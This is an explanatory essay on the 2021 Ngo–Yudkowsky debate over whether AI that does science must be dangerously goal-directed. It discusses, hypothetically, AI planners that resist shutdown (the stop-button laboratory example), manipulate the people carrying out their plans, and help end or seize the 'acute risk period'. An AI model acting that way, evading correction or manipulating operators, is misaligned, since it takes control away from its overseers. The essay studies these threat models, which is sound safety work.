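# Ngo and Yudkowsky on whether doing science requires dangerous consequentialism

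## The October 2021 conversation and its terms

In September and October 2021, two AI researchers, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, held a series of written debates about the dangers of advanced AI. In their last exchange, a text chat on 4 October 2021, they discussed whether an AI system could do serious scientific research without the general, goal-directed search that Yudkowsky considers dangerous. They also argued about whether limited AI systems, or governments, could prevent a catastrophe from more powerful AI.

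The question matters in practice because Ngo hoped that AI would do much of the research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Researchers expect alignment to be hardest for systems more capable than people. Ngo's plan requires AI that is good at research and still safe enough to use, and he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether anyone is likely to build it in time.

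Ngo worked at OpenAI, the company that made GPT-3. He had joined in 2021 and had earlier been a safety researcher at DeepMind, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, a news report on his later resignation. During the chat he said that devising governance plans was "in some sense" his full-time job, though he felt behind people who had thought about governance for longer. Yudkowsky had argued since the early 2000s that AI might threaten human survival. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend. Nate Soares facilitated, though he was not a neutral party, since he was then MIRI's executive director. He called breaks, asked each man to paraphrase the other and offered to interrupt when the discussion became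 too abstract. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run effects of AI, added comments on the history of weapons treaties.

MIRI collected the exchanges as the "Late 2021 MIRI Conversations" and barely edited the logs. The chat of 4 October 2021 did not appear until 21 February 2022, so its remarks about the current state of AI describe the autumn of 2021.

### The exchanges before it

Ngo and Yudkowsky began on 5 September, when Ngo suggested that AI systems might do most of the alignment work themselves and the two compared theorem-proving, science and taking over the world as tasks for a machine. On 8 September Yudkowsky tried to explain consequentialism, his name for the kind of search he thinks dangerous, and Ngo asked whether a system could make excellent plans without being dangerous in that way. On 14 September they discussed how far the concept can be relied on, and Ngo asked what successful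 predictions the theory behind it had made. They then discussed governments, which Yudkowsky thought would probably prepare for advanced AI no better than they had for the mortgage defaults of 2007.

Ngo had mostly asked questions until 25 September, when he set out his own claims in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. He wrote that AI had mastered chess, Go and protein structure prediction with systems far less general than people had thought necessary, and that he expected the same for theorem-proving, programming, many white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research.

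In their October 2021 chat, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether doing science requires dangerous consequentialism. They talked for about four hours, with a half-hour break. They spent most of that time on GPT-3 and the thinking a scientist has to do, and the last 45 minutes on nuclear weapons, AI chips and what governments might be able to do.

Summarizing the debate was difficult throughout. Yudkowsky corrected many phrases in Ngo's summaries, and in a note of 6 November he asked readers to write "Eliezer replied that" and never "Eliezer's main idea is that". He explained that what he argues at length depends on where the other person gets stuck. He told Ngo, for example, that he had spent little time talking about consequentialism until people started disputing it. The series closed later in November with a log in which Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, went back over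 summaries of this debate.

### Consequentialism

Yudkowsky uses "consequentialism" to mean a way of producing behaviour, not the ethical view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. In the sense he gave the word in his 8 September conversation with Ngo, a consequentialist system "searches paths through time and selects high-scoring ones for output". A path through time is the course of events that would follow from some action or plan.

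Yudkowsky had tried a more abstract version three days earlier. It has a possible input *x*, a function *f* that gives the result of *x*, and a function *s* that scores results. The problem is to find an *x* for which *s*(*f*(*x*)) is high. In a chess program, for example, *x* is a move, *f* gives the positions likely to follow, and *s* is the program's estimate of who is winning. He kept the language abstract because he had found that people given a more specific version would propose a slightly different design and assume that the description didn't cover it.

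The searcher does not have to think about consequences in words. When Ngo asked whether animals search in this way, Yudkowsky gave the example of a cat hunting mice. Between seeing the mouse and moving, the cat arrives at movements that end with a caught mouse, and it still does so when its surroundings change. Yudkowsky takes this consistency as a sign that some search has taken place, either in the cat or in the process that shaped it.

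The search is harder to find inside the cat, which does not obviously imagine plans and compare them. On Yudkowsky's account, evolution built the cat's brain, and each failed hunt adjusts little pieces all over it. Later those pieces just respond to what the cat sees, but past hunts have changed them so that they all push towards catching the mouse. Someone who inspected the neurons one at a time might not find any part that searches. Yudkowsky called the cat a "baby consequentialist", but he accepted Ngo's point that some parts of a brain, such as the visual cortex, mostly recognise patterns and do little searching. People also search more explicitly, by picturing several plans and picking one, and he counted this as part of the reason that people have spacecraft and cats do not.

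Ngo used "consequentialism" more narrowly. In his summary of 10 September, he defined it as problem-solving skill together with the use of that skill to choose actions that achieve goals. By that definition, a system could reason about consequences to describe the best plan for a hypothetical situation without being a consequentialist. Yudkowsky replied that such a system might be somewhat safer but would be very close to the dangerous kind. On 4 October he still used the word broadly, saying that natural selection had left "shards" of consequentialism in the thoughts of human scientists.

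### Shallow and deep cognition

Both men had in mind GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It is a large neural network trained to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing. Its most striking ability was to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Ngo singled out this ability in a podcast interview, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022).

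Yudkowsky described the inside of GPT-3 as an interaction among enormous numbers of memorised shallow patterns. The speakers informally used "shallow cognition" to mean recombining such patterns, and "deep cognition" to mean general problem-solving that carries over to unfamiliar domains. In the first September conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a possible test, giving a system an example slightly outside its training data to see whether it fails. Yudkowsky wanted to give the example of a model that might learn to compute 27 × 18 but still be unable to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. However, OpenAI's code-writing model Codex had just shown how close those two abilities are.

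When Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in October, Yudkowsky gave examples of deep thinking, such as throwing away generalisations that had governed one's earlier answers, inventing new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask. He also treated depth as a matter of degree. He said that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo probably thought more deeply than the chess computer Deep Blue, but much less deeply than people once thought Go would require.

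In his written statement, Ngo argued that there is a continuous spectrum from memorising patterns to general intelligence, because a system storing more and more patterns must start to understand them at a higher level of abstraction. Yudkowsky replied that one could believe this and still doubt that systems built like GPT-3 would ever reach human depth. Nobody in the exchange offered a way to measure depth, so it was hard to find a prediction on which the two would bet differently.

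### Narrow AI, AGI and pivotal acts

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can learn and reason across domains at least as broadly as a person. Ngo told Filan that the concept is still imprecise and that people mean three things by generality: coping with a wide range of environments, learning a new task from very few demonstrations, and acting coherently over weeks or months. Narrow AI is strong in some domains but lacks that breadth. The speakers' example in October was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They agreed that AlphaFold does only a small part of the work required to design new molecular machines, because it cannot invent the new concepts required. Ngo expected people to find increasingly clever ways to use narrow systems for more of the work.

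Ngo also distinguished two kinds of reinforcement learning (training by reward): task-based, where developers reward a system for doing well on bounded tasks, and open-ended, where they reward it for reaching long-term goals in rich environments. In September, Ngo thought that most of the risk of catastrophe came from the open-ended kind, and that this danger was a long way off because real-world feedback on long-term goals arrives so slowly. Yudkowsky replied that he could agree with a version of Ngo's hopes for task-based training, but only because the tasks were bounded.

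"Pivotal act" is Yudkowsky's term for an action that stops anyone from later building an AI that destroys the world. When he introduced it on 5 September, he said that in the best case he could see, a very few groups would have AGI to themselves for three months to two years. Then too many others would have it, and one of them would scale it up to the point of disaster. He argued that somebody would therefore have to use an early AGI to prevent this. His stock example of an act on the right scale, which he said he did not plan to carry out, was melting all the GPUs, the chips that train and run AI. Soares called the dangerous interval the "acute risk period". Ngo agreed to argue within this framework but said it "builds in doom by default", and he later told Filan that the world might simply handle the problem as people realized its scale.

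### The two positions

Ngo expected AI to become superhuman at many kinds of research before it became dangerously good at seeking power. Research, including alignment research, seemed to him to need less agency, by which he roughly meant large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods. He did not think this gap would last forever. He told Filan that he largely accepted Yudkowsky's worry about extremely intelligent systems, and he saw their disagreement as being about systems slightly, or even noticeably, better than people at a wide range of tasks.

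Yudkowsky expects the systems that people build to acquire both abilities together. In October Ngo imagined developers training a model on scientific papers until it produced credible hypotheses about nanotechnology. Yudkowsky replied that success would probably mean their training had made the model too deep to be safe. He was describing what would happen "in practice", and granted that a superintelligence might be able to build an exception. In September, when Ngo wrote that a capable AI "will need to" search in a general way, Yudkowsky objected that very little is necessary across the whole space of possible designs, and that the first AGI within reach is liable to work in whatever ways are easiest. He also said in October that he could not absolutely rule out a system that does science by thinking ten thousand shallow thoughts a minute.

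Yudkowsky already grants that a harmless AI scientist could exist, so a design for one that nobody knows how to build would not count against his position. Several years in which ordinary AI development produced excellent and harmless AI scientists would seriously weaken it.

### What Soares thought remained in dispute

Ngo and Yudkowsky stopped without settling the matter. About twenty minutes later, Soares posted his view of the two disagreements that remained. In his view, they disagreed about whether "deep generality" is a good concept, whether acquiring it quickly turns an AI system from harmless into frightening, and whether the systems people build will in practice acquire it before systems without it have ended the period of acute risk. He thought they also disagreed about how easily politics, or unfrightening AI systems alone, could end that period.

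Three weeks earlier, in the 14 September conversation, he had combined these into a single question about whether "non-scary cognition" could end the danger, or at least last long enough for people to study it and learn to align what came next. In October he suspected that progress on the second disagreement would have to wait for Ngo, who had just said that his next step was to develop concrete governance plans he was excited about, which he expected to take quite a long time. Soares wanted to continue with the first. Progress on either would change how much the other matters, because if ending the period of acute risk takes less, people have less need for a system deep enough to be dangerous.

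## Arguments from theory about the thinking that science needs

### From theorems to experiments

The amount of general thinking an AI scientist needs depends on its task. On 5 September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky compared three kinds of research: proving theorems, analysing data the system did not collect, and active science, where the system also designs experiments. Yudkowsky thought the danger increased in that order.

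Yudkowsky worried least about AI that proves theorems. He thought developers might be able to build a shallow system that proved something just out of human reach, such as the ABC conjecture, a disputed statement about whole numbers. It would learn huge numbers of proof patterns through self-play and search through combinations of them, without understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. Because mathematicians pursue goals, proving small results on the way to large ones, he expected such a system to need an outer program to direct its search, like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. But he thought that program might be strong enough without being able to reflect on itself. Commenting later on Ngo's written statement, he said he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends, but less so with one designing nanomachinery.

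Yudkowsky considers science more dangerous than formal proof for three reasons. People have to understand and judge scientific results, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. A scientific system also has to model the real world to form hypotheses about it. And it may have to plan experiments, which means searching for a set-up whose results will show which hypothesis is right. In his notation for consequentialism, *x* is the experiment, *f*(*x*) is what happens, and *s* scores how well the result separates the hypotheses.

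A system that only analyses other people's data does not have to plan experiments. Yudkowsky accepted that this was a real difference and called such work "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". He still thought training could accidentally produce an active scientist, if that was a simple way to do the analysis.

Ngo replied that modelling the world is a matter of degree. Some physics is barely distinguishable from mathematics, and a file of results from the Large Hadron Collider is very different from what a person sees and hears while moving around. Influencing the world is also a matter of degree, since a good scientist needs to do much less of it than a chief executive. Ngo thought that a system could have a limited ability to reason about its influence, and that the extent of this ability might depend on its training data. For example, an agent trained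 on experiments that last a few hours or days could become excellent at them and still forget what it was doing after a month, because nobody had trained it to remember for that long.

Yudkowsky thought the amount mattered less than the abilities needed to have any at all. He said that asking people in the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine is not much different from asking them for a hundred million. He also doubted that limits set in training would hold. His example was Transformer-XL, a language model trained to attend to about 380 tokens (short pieces of text), which had then worked with about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by the tenfold increase. The example shows that a system can exceed a limit its developers set during training, but it does little to settle the matter because it is about how much text a model can use, not how long it can pursue a goal.

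### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky illustrates the link between science and danger with a system that learns to drive red cars. Even if its developers never show it a blue car, it will be able to drive one, because driving does not depend on the paint. They can try to make it refuse to drive blue cars, but they can't easily make it unable to drive them while keeping it good at driving red ones. Similarly, a system that does science might never make plans against people, yet be very close to being able to make them.

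The analogy rests on a claim about training. A hard problem contains many smaller problems. Although training could in principle find a separate trick for each, Yudkowsky expects it to first find ways of thinking that fit together and work on all of them. Those ways of thinking will also work on problems the developers never set.

This is a reasonable account of why abilities spread, but the car example does not show how far they spread. Everyone already knows that paint makes no difference to driving. The dispute is over whether designing an experiment and outwitting the operators are as similar as driving two cars of different colors. Yudkowsky told Ngo that people who do not know how thinking works will think its parts are more separate than they are. Ngo answered that ignorance can also make people lump different abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who had never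 heard of eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that anything able to see could also hear.

In November, Rohin Shah used the car analogy against Yudkowsky in a discussion published as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*. Yudkowsky had argued that good behaviour learned on weak, safe tasks would probably not carry over to powerful ones. Shah replied that the same argument would imply that a robot trained to drive cars of one colour could not drive cars of the other, which nobody would accept. Yudkowsky answered that he expected the ability to carry over but expected "corrigibility", or willingness to accept correction and shutdown, to fail.

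Soares argued that the difference arises because every training task rewards thinking that works across domains, whereas human values are complicated and absent from most tasks. Shah thought that a lot of human values were implicit in internet text, and that training on human feedback came even closer to those values. The point about human feedback is the stronger part of his reply, because a system that predicts text well may know what people value without acting on it.

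### A planner for hypothetical situations

On 8 September, Ngo suggested separating the ability to plan from the pursuit of a goal. He imagined people giving a system a hypothetical situation and a goal, and the system writing a plan. The plan would work if somebody followed it in that situation, but the system would not be trying to achieve anything in the real world.

Yudkowsky granted that such a planner might be somewhat safer, but he doubted that training would reliably produce a system that cared only about hypothetical situations. Even if it did, someone could describe the real world to the system as a hypothetical one, and it would become dangerous without any internal change. In his view the danger lay in "the structure of planning". He noted that a simple program could output a safe plan for saving the world by printing "Hey Richard, go save the world!" A useful plan is hard to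 find because the planner has to understand many complicated things and work out a path through them, and he considered that work dangerous.

By Ngo's narrower definition, the planner would be a consequentialist only if it chose what to tell people to achieve its own goals, which might involve misleading them. He did not think planning and manipulation were entirely separable, but wondered whether training could produce a system that spent 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky said 1% manipulation would be lethal in a system that designs nanomachines.

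Having people carry out the plans could still help. Shah (2022), in a summary of the debate for his *Alignment Newsletter*, agreed with Yudkowsky that high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning. But if a system only states its plans, a plan that causes extinction has to be complicated enough that the people following it do not realise it will do so. Shah thought that precautions like this might be enough for systems up to the level of intelligence needed to end the danger.

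When Soares and Shah discussed the same planner, Soares said that he would be capable of helping aliens improve their world but would not be motivated to. Shah concluded that the danger requires a badly motivated planner. Soares then conceded that a powerful system that only produced plans for achieving a given goal while accepting correction would mostly solve the problem, but said that the hard part is aiming it. So even on MIRI's side, the danger depends on how the planner ranks its plans as well as on how powerful its planning is.

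### An illustration with two designs

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a planner has to choose between two designs for an automated laboratory that will make a new material. Design A has a stop button. It succeeds 90% of the time if left alone, but its operators stop it 30% of the time, so overall it succeeds 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the time. Design B succeeds 85% of the time, and nobody can stop it.

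A planner that ranks the designs by their chance of producing the material picks B, because interruptions lower A's score. The planner does not have to dislike the operators or want to survive. B scores higher whenever the planner expects the operators to stop A more than about 5.6% of the time. But if the planner's model contains no operators, it compares 90% with 85% and picks A.

Yudkowsky therefore has to show that a system trained to do hard science will usually model its operators and use that knowledge when it ranks plans, while Ngo has to show that a system can do useful science without doing so and that ordinary training is likely to produce such a system first. Ngo suggested comparing the extra reward a system for designing nanomachines would get from modelling people with what it would get from becoming a better engineer. Yudkowsky did not think this comparison would settle the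 question, because humans acquired many abilities that evolution never rewarded directly.

A planner could also know about the operators and still choose A. If the operators stop the laboratory for good reasons, a score that reflected what they wanted would not count every stop as a failure. Shah similarly wrote that consequentialist reasoning is only frightening if it is aimed at a bad goal. He thought there was a realistic chance that it would be aimed at a good enough one without much alignment effort.

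Soares compared a good plan to a laser that has to hit a distant target through fog and mirrors. To work, the plan must correct for whatever would divert it. People who shut a system down also divert its plan, so they are asking for a plan that overcomes every obstacle except them. MIRI's researchers had tried to show that this conflict was only superficial, but Soares said that they had failed. Their failure is evidence that it is hard to design an idealised planner that allows itself to be shut down. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, which may not behave like idealised planners.

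### Inventing nanotechnology

In October, Ngo asked which mental steps are needed to invent nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky answered with his examples of deep thinking, such as inventing new ways to represent a question. He argued that this is so hard for a shallow system because there are too few examples to learn from. A Go program can play millions of games against itself, but simulating a billion attempts at building nanomachines would take too much computation. The system would have to apply what it had learned elsewhere to an unfamiliar domain. Yudkowsky asked why anything that powerful would fail to notice that the world contains humans, or to notice itself.

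AlphaFold did not face this difficulty, because its developers could train it on a large collection of known protein structures. Yudkowsky had said in September that if designing nanomachines were the same kind of problem, people might be able to do it safely with a successor to AlphaFold. He did not believe it was. He said AlphaFold could neither invent the new concepts nor do anything with them.

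Ngo suggested that if developers had too few simulations, they could train another narrow system to help produce more. Yudkowsky replied that they would not have enough samples to train that system either. His reply is good if all the information has to come from the same expensive experiments. But chemists can train a network on a limited number of slow quantum-mechanical calculations and then use it to run much faster simulations. Those simulations would give a narrow system more to learn from, though they would not supply the new concepts.

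They also disagreed about how much engineering depends on deep principles. Ngo gave the example of a car, which has thousands of parts that each do a specific thing, and suggested that people could build early engines without much theory. Yudkowsky said that steam engines did not work until engineers had the mathematics of heat. Ngo accepted this, but the history supports his suggestion more than he realised. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, and Sadi Carnot did not publish his theory of heat engines until 1824. Yudkowsky's example therefore does not show that tinkering with molecules is much harder than tinkering with pistons, although it may be.

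Ngo found the argument about missing concepts fairly persuasive. It made him more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence would bring a sudden jump in what AI can do. It also made him expect AGI to take longer, which would leave more time to use narrow systems. He wasn't sure how much of his reaction came from a general feeling that "intelligence is magic".

### Effort and insight

Ngo then described two models of scientific discovery. In one, scientists have to make a deliberate effort to pursue a goal as they choose and test hypotheses. In the other, discovery depends on flashes of insight from pattern-matching that has little to do with the insights' effects on the world. The second model would support his position, since a system might supply insights without having goals of its own.

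Yudkowsky said that the first model was true and the second false. He compared the mind to a watch, whose minute and second hands share a battery and a timing mechanism, though someone who sees only the face might think they move for unrelated reasons. In the same way, insights come to people who were looking in the right sort of place, and past successes and failures have trained the intuition even of those who rely on it alone.

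Ngo thought that the first model was probably closer to the truth for human scientists, but that this might be because evolution had hardly optimised people for science. Sport might be a better comparison, because people are well adapted to physical activity. A coach tells a player what to practise, but the player improves mostly by developing better intuitions through practice. An AI scientist might be like the player, with people as the coach.

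Yudkowsky explains how an intuition can be useful without any planning at the time, but this does not show that an intuition trained on chemistry would also help a system resist being shut down. That depends on whether the training rewarded anything similar or the intuition is general enough to carry over.

### How training might shape an AI scientist

Ngo expected task-based reinforcement learning, open-ended reinforcement learning and self-supervised training all to contribute to AGI. In self-supervised training, a model learns by predicting parts of its data, as GPT-3 did. Of the three, open-ended reinforcement learning worried him most.

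Ngo thought that danger was far off partly because feedback from the real world is slow, and partly because rich artificial environments would be hard to create. Yudkowsky disagreed about the environments, because setting a difficult problem usually takes less effort than solving it. He expected developers to have more trouble making AIs smarter than making environments that challenged them. If he is right, the difficulty of creating environments is a weaker barrier than Ngo thought, though feedback from the real world would still be slow.

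The line between bounded and open-ended training also becomes less clear as research projects get longer. Speaking to Filan in 2022, Ngo criticised proposals for "myopic" AI, which would care only about the near future, and argued that a highly competent system must have been under some pressure to achieve things over long periods. At least for research that takes months, this counts against his earlier hope that training on short tasks would leave a capable agent without long-term coherence.

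In the same interview, Ngo said he shared Yudkowsky's worry about extremely intelligent systems. He argued that an intelligent system has to break a goal into smaller ones and find means to each, and that the more capable it is, the less natural it becomes to make an exception for people when choosing those means. But he thought Yudkowsky was reasoning too much from the theoretical limit of intelligence, which he compared to designing a train by asking what happens as it approaches the speed of light. He used dog breeding to show how far real training can be from that limit. A dog that took over the world would in theory do very well under the rewards that breeders offer, but breeding does not push dogs' motives in that direction.

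Shah expected AI's shallow rules of thumb to become gradually less shallow until they amounted to the kind of planning Yudkowsky describes. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. A gradual change would give people more chances to study systems that plan a little, but people might still not find a solution in time.

It is hard to choose between these views because the theory is imprecise. In a public discussion after the debate, Yudkowsky suggested that consequentialism was more like probability theory than Newton's theory of gravity, and that Ngo should ask how people know that real systems resemble the abstraction. Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense, because he could not tell whether it was defined well enough to make predictions. Yudkowsky's question is a fair way to judge a mathematical tool, but he still needs evidence that the first useful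 AI scientists will closely resemble the abstraction.

### Later arguments about AI scientists

Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett (2024) made a fuller case for Yudkowsky's side in a MIRI report, *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training Powerful AI*. They considered AI that could greatly speed up hard, novel science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or curing cancer. They argued that its behaviour would be approximately consequentialist, because people would have to specify such a task by its outcome and the system would have to overcome unforeseen obstacles.

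This is a better argument than the one about cars because it gives a specific reason for the abilities to occur together. A system that is good at getting around unexpected obstacles in a laboratory may also be good at getting around its operators. But the argument is strongest for a system that runs a whole project. If people choose the goals, deal with the obstacles and give the system one limited question at a time, they do some of the steering themselves. Soares argued in September 2021 that a team of people and AI that keeps revising its plans is still consequentialist insofar as the plans work, but that may be true of the team without being true of the AI.

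*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a system that would fill this more limited role, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would keep track of their uncertainty, so the system could give probabilities for several explanations instead of committing to one.

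The proposal is close to Ngo's hypothetical planner, and Yudkowsky's objection applies to it too. Someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would most probably achieve some goal and carrying out the answer. The proposal also depends on training a system to give accurate answers and not to choose answers for their effects on people. Bengio and colleagues set out a research plan but don't present a finished system that could show whether this works.

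If it did work, the system could assess the two laboratory designs while keeping the operators in its model. It would report that A succeeds 63% of the time and B 85%, and that nobody can stop B. People would then have to choose between them.

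## Evidence from human intelligence and from AI in mathematics and science

### Between the village idiot and Einstein

Ngo and Yudkowsky could not settle by theory how much general intelligence research needs, so Ngo also argued from the differences between people. Yudkowsky had long held that a village idiot and Albert Einstein are close together on the scale of possible minds, with chimpanzees far below both. On 4 October Ngo used this picture to argue against him, making three claims. First, AI will do research better than a village idiot before anyone builds AGI. Second, a village idiot still has the core of general intelligence that Yudkowsky thinks chimpanzees lack. Third, the village idiot's brain works in much the same way as Einstein's, so it would be odd for narrow AI to pass one and stall before reaching the other.

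Yudkowsky doubted the first claim. He suspected that if the usual way of training neural networks produced little general intelligence, it would reach its limit somewhere below the village idiot. Ngo called that a strong prediction. Yudkowsky conceded that the interval between the two people was a little wider than he used to think, because DeepMind's Go programs had taken a couple of years to go from professional strength to beating everyone.

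Ngo's first claim sets a low standard. Yudkowsky worried that "village idiot" suggested a damaged mind, so Ngo substituted a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence. Ngo agreed that such a person was very unlikely to contribute to science, so a machine can match their scientific output without doing any science. It is harder to say whether output rises steadily with ability. Yudkowsky thought that science combines a few very shallow steps, many medium ones and an occasional very deep one, and fails if any are missing. If so, two people with similar brains can differ enormously in what they discover, and narrow AI could still stall between their levels.

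Ngo asked how much science would slow down if everyone's IQ fell by 30 points. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be surprised if such a civilisation never reached AGI. Ngo found it a strange coincidence that humanity should be so close to the minimum intelligence needed, but Yudkowsky replied that if a less intelligent species could do science, it would already have done so and would be having the conversation in humanity's place. This explains well why the first species to do science only just manages it. But Ngo pointed out that people can improve a plough by tinkering and could never have reached relativity that way. Yudkowsky took the short distance from farming to computers as a sign that the abilities behind aqueducts carry over very widely. Ngo thought domain-specific instincts could also take a mind a long way, as they do in football and music.

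### Chimpanzees and culture

This stemmed from a disagreement about why humans have technology and chimpanzees do not. As Ngo understood him, Yudkowsky expected a sharp change in AI mainly because humans had gone through one. Ngo doubted that human thinking had changed so fundamentally, since the two species' brains are very similar and evolution had little time to separate them. He listed three differences: humans' bigger brains, their small adaptations for learning from each other (such as infants' close attention to language), and the rich culture they grow up in. He thought chimpanzees have fairly general intelligence that evolution never directed at technology. Because developers train AI on human culture from the start, he did not expect later systems to gain much more from it.

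Ngo then imagined a species with a chimpanzee's general intelligence that was as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival. He claimed it would be superhuman at research, even in new areas of science. Yudkowsky had trouble picturing this, and Ngo called it a "pretty weird thought experiment" that might not add much.

Yudkowsky also argued from culture that if human history contained one strange threshold, the history of AI will probably contain others. Ngo expected fewer, because people will do whatever AI can't yet do and so smooth out its effects. Yudkowsky noted that people can't run more of a human brain but might be able to run more of an AI. Ngo replied that in 2021 it was hard to use extra computing power once a network was trained. Yudkowsky thought this difficulty would push people to invent designs that could use the extra power. OpenAI's work on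 fluid equations later showed that he was right.

Carl Shulman suggested that a mind could cross a threshold in ability without any new kind of thinking, because making fewer mistakes per step lets it follow much longer chains of reasoning. If an argument has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the argument about 37% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete it about 90% of the time. Gradual improvement can therefore produce a sudden change in what a system can finish, so it is risky to infer a new kind of thinking from a sudden success.

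Yudkowsky said he had a more detailed account of what separates general intelligence from systems like GPT-3, but would not publish it because a correct account might help people build AGI. That may be a good reason, but it meant Ngo could not compare the account with his own explanation.

### GPT-3 and a person at the 10th percentile

Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how capable GPT-3 was. Ngo thought that with the right prompt it might make some interesting and partly sensible claims about advanced science, and that GPT-4 was even more likely to. Yudkowsky considered a person at the 10th percentile far more capable than GPT-3. He said that GPT-3 had read more but had less depth, and that it could not have invented the handaxe. Ngo doubted that people at the 10th percentile invent handaxes either.

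Ngo proposed having a person study an economics textbook for a month, then answer the same questions as GPT-3, such as whether a price goes up or down when supply increases. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from a textbook. He said that for a fair comparison, the person should read 1,000 Reddit arguments about inflation, write some more, and have somebody say whether they sounded real. When Ngo asked what percentage of people could beat GPT-3 after a month with the textbook, Yudkowsky answered with a shrug. Ngo then offered him a choice of 0.5%, 5% or 50%, and Yudkowsky objected that nobody could pass as a calculator by reading an arithmetic textbook.

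Ngo and Yudkowsky could not agree on a test because Ngo wanted to compare the quality of answers, while Yudkowsky wanted to measure how much a mind learns from given data and whether it can come up with anything new. Yudkowsky said that if a later GPT could argue as well as an economics professor by repeating arguments from the internet, that would show no ability to do science. Ngo replied that many professors may never have made an argument that no other professor had made. Peer review could not serve as the test either, because Yudkowsky did not trust it. He recalled that three MIT students had already fooled journals with computer-generated papers. Mathematics has since provided a better test, because a proof of an open problem is new and a computer can check it.

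### What they predicted in 2021

Neither man had much of a forecasting record to rely on. Ngo admitted that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared. Yudkowsky could not think of any particular predictions he had made between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would do before AGI. He also counted GPT-3 as some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, later the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had predicted something like it. Their statements about mathematics and science in autumn 2021 were more specific:

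| Date | Speaker | Forecast | Condition or confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September | Ngo | AI will be superhuman at proving theorems and at many types of scientific research | Before AGI |
| 25 September | Yudkowsky | "Pretty fine" with AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, but not with AI designing nanomachinery | Before the world ends |
| 4 October | Ngo | Mathematics is like Go, so AI can do it shallowly | Needs some new techniques |
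| 4 October | Yudkowsky | Mathematics is shallower than science | Perhaps not as shallow as Go |
| 4 October | Yudkowsky | GPT-4 will not produce correct science papers | "Pretty sure" |
| 4 October | Yudkowsky | GPT-5 will not either | "Largely"; assumes GPT-3's architecture with more layers and training |

Yudkowsky also considered whether people might somehow get science papers out of shallow techniques within five years, by October 2026. He thought such a system would probably have learned enough shallow things to add up to something deep. He could imagine being surprised by an "incredibly mentally shallow" scientist that succeeded by having 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. He compared predicting this to guessing in 2014 that AI would master Go before self-driving cars arrived.

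He also said that the tasks AI masters unexpectedly early are the ones that need shallower thinking than people had supposed. This is plausible, but it makes his view hard to test, because when AI succeeds at a task, he can conclude either that the task needed only shallow thinking or that the system was capable of deep thinking.

### Mathematics up to December 2026

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, is the closest of the recent successes to the kind of prover Yudkowsky had said might be shallow. A language model proposes computer programs, and another program scores them and keeps the best for further changes. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, thought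 an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of the results with some months of work. The mathematicians chose the problems and how to score the answers, so the system had little need to model anything outside those problems.

In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* described this as only the second solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarised OpenAI's account of the work. Different groups of agents, or copies of the model working at the same time, tried variants of the problem, and OpenAI's coding system passed insights between the groups. The successful group contained about 10,000 agents and took 88 hours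 to reach a solution. Writing the solution in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof, and verifying it took another 17 hours.

If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they did about as much work as a single agent would do in 100 years. That amount of thinking resembles the amount in the surprise Yudkowsky imagined, but it is little evidence of how shallow the thoughts were. It is also hard to say how much people contributed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI's work had drawn on private sessions in which he and Levent Alpöge used the company's coding system. OpenAI denied the allegations.

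Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's general-purpose language model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line, which would tightly limit how irregularly prime numbers occur. In August, Anthropic had reported that an unreleased research version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but showed that at least 67.2% of these zeros lie on the line, up from the previous lower bound of 41.6%.

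Alpöge released the full proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis and ran several independent checkers on it. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

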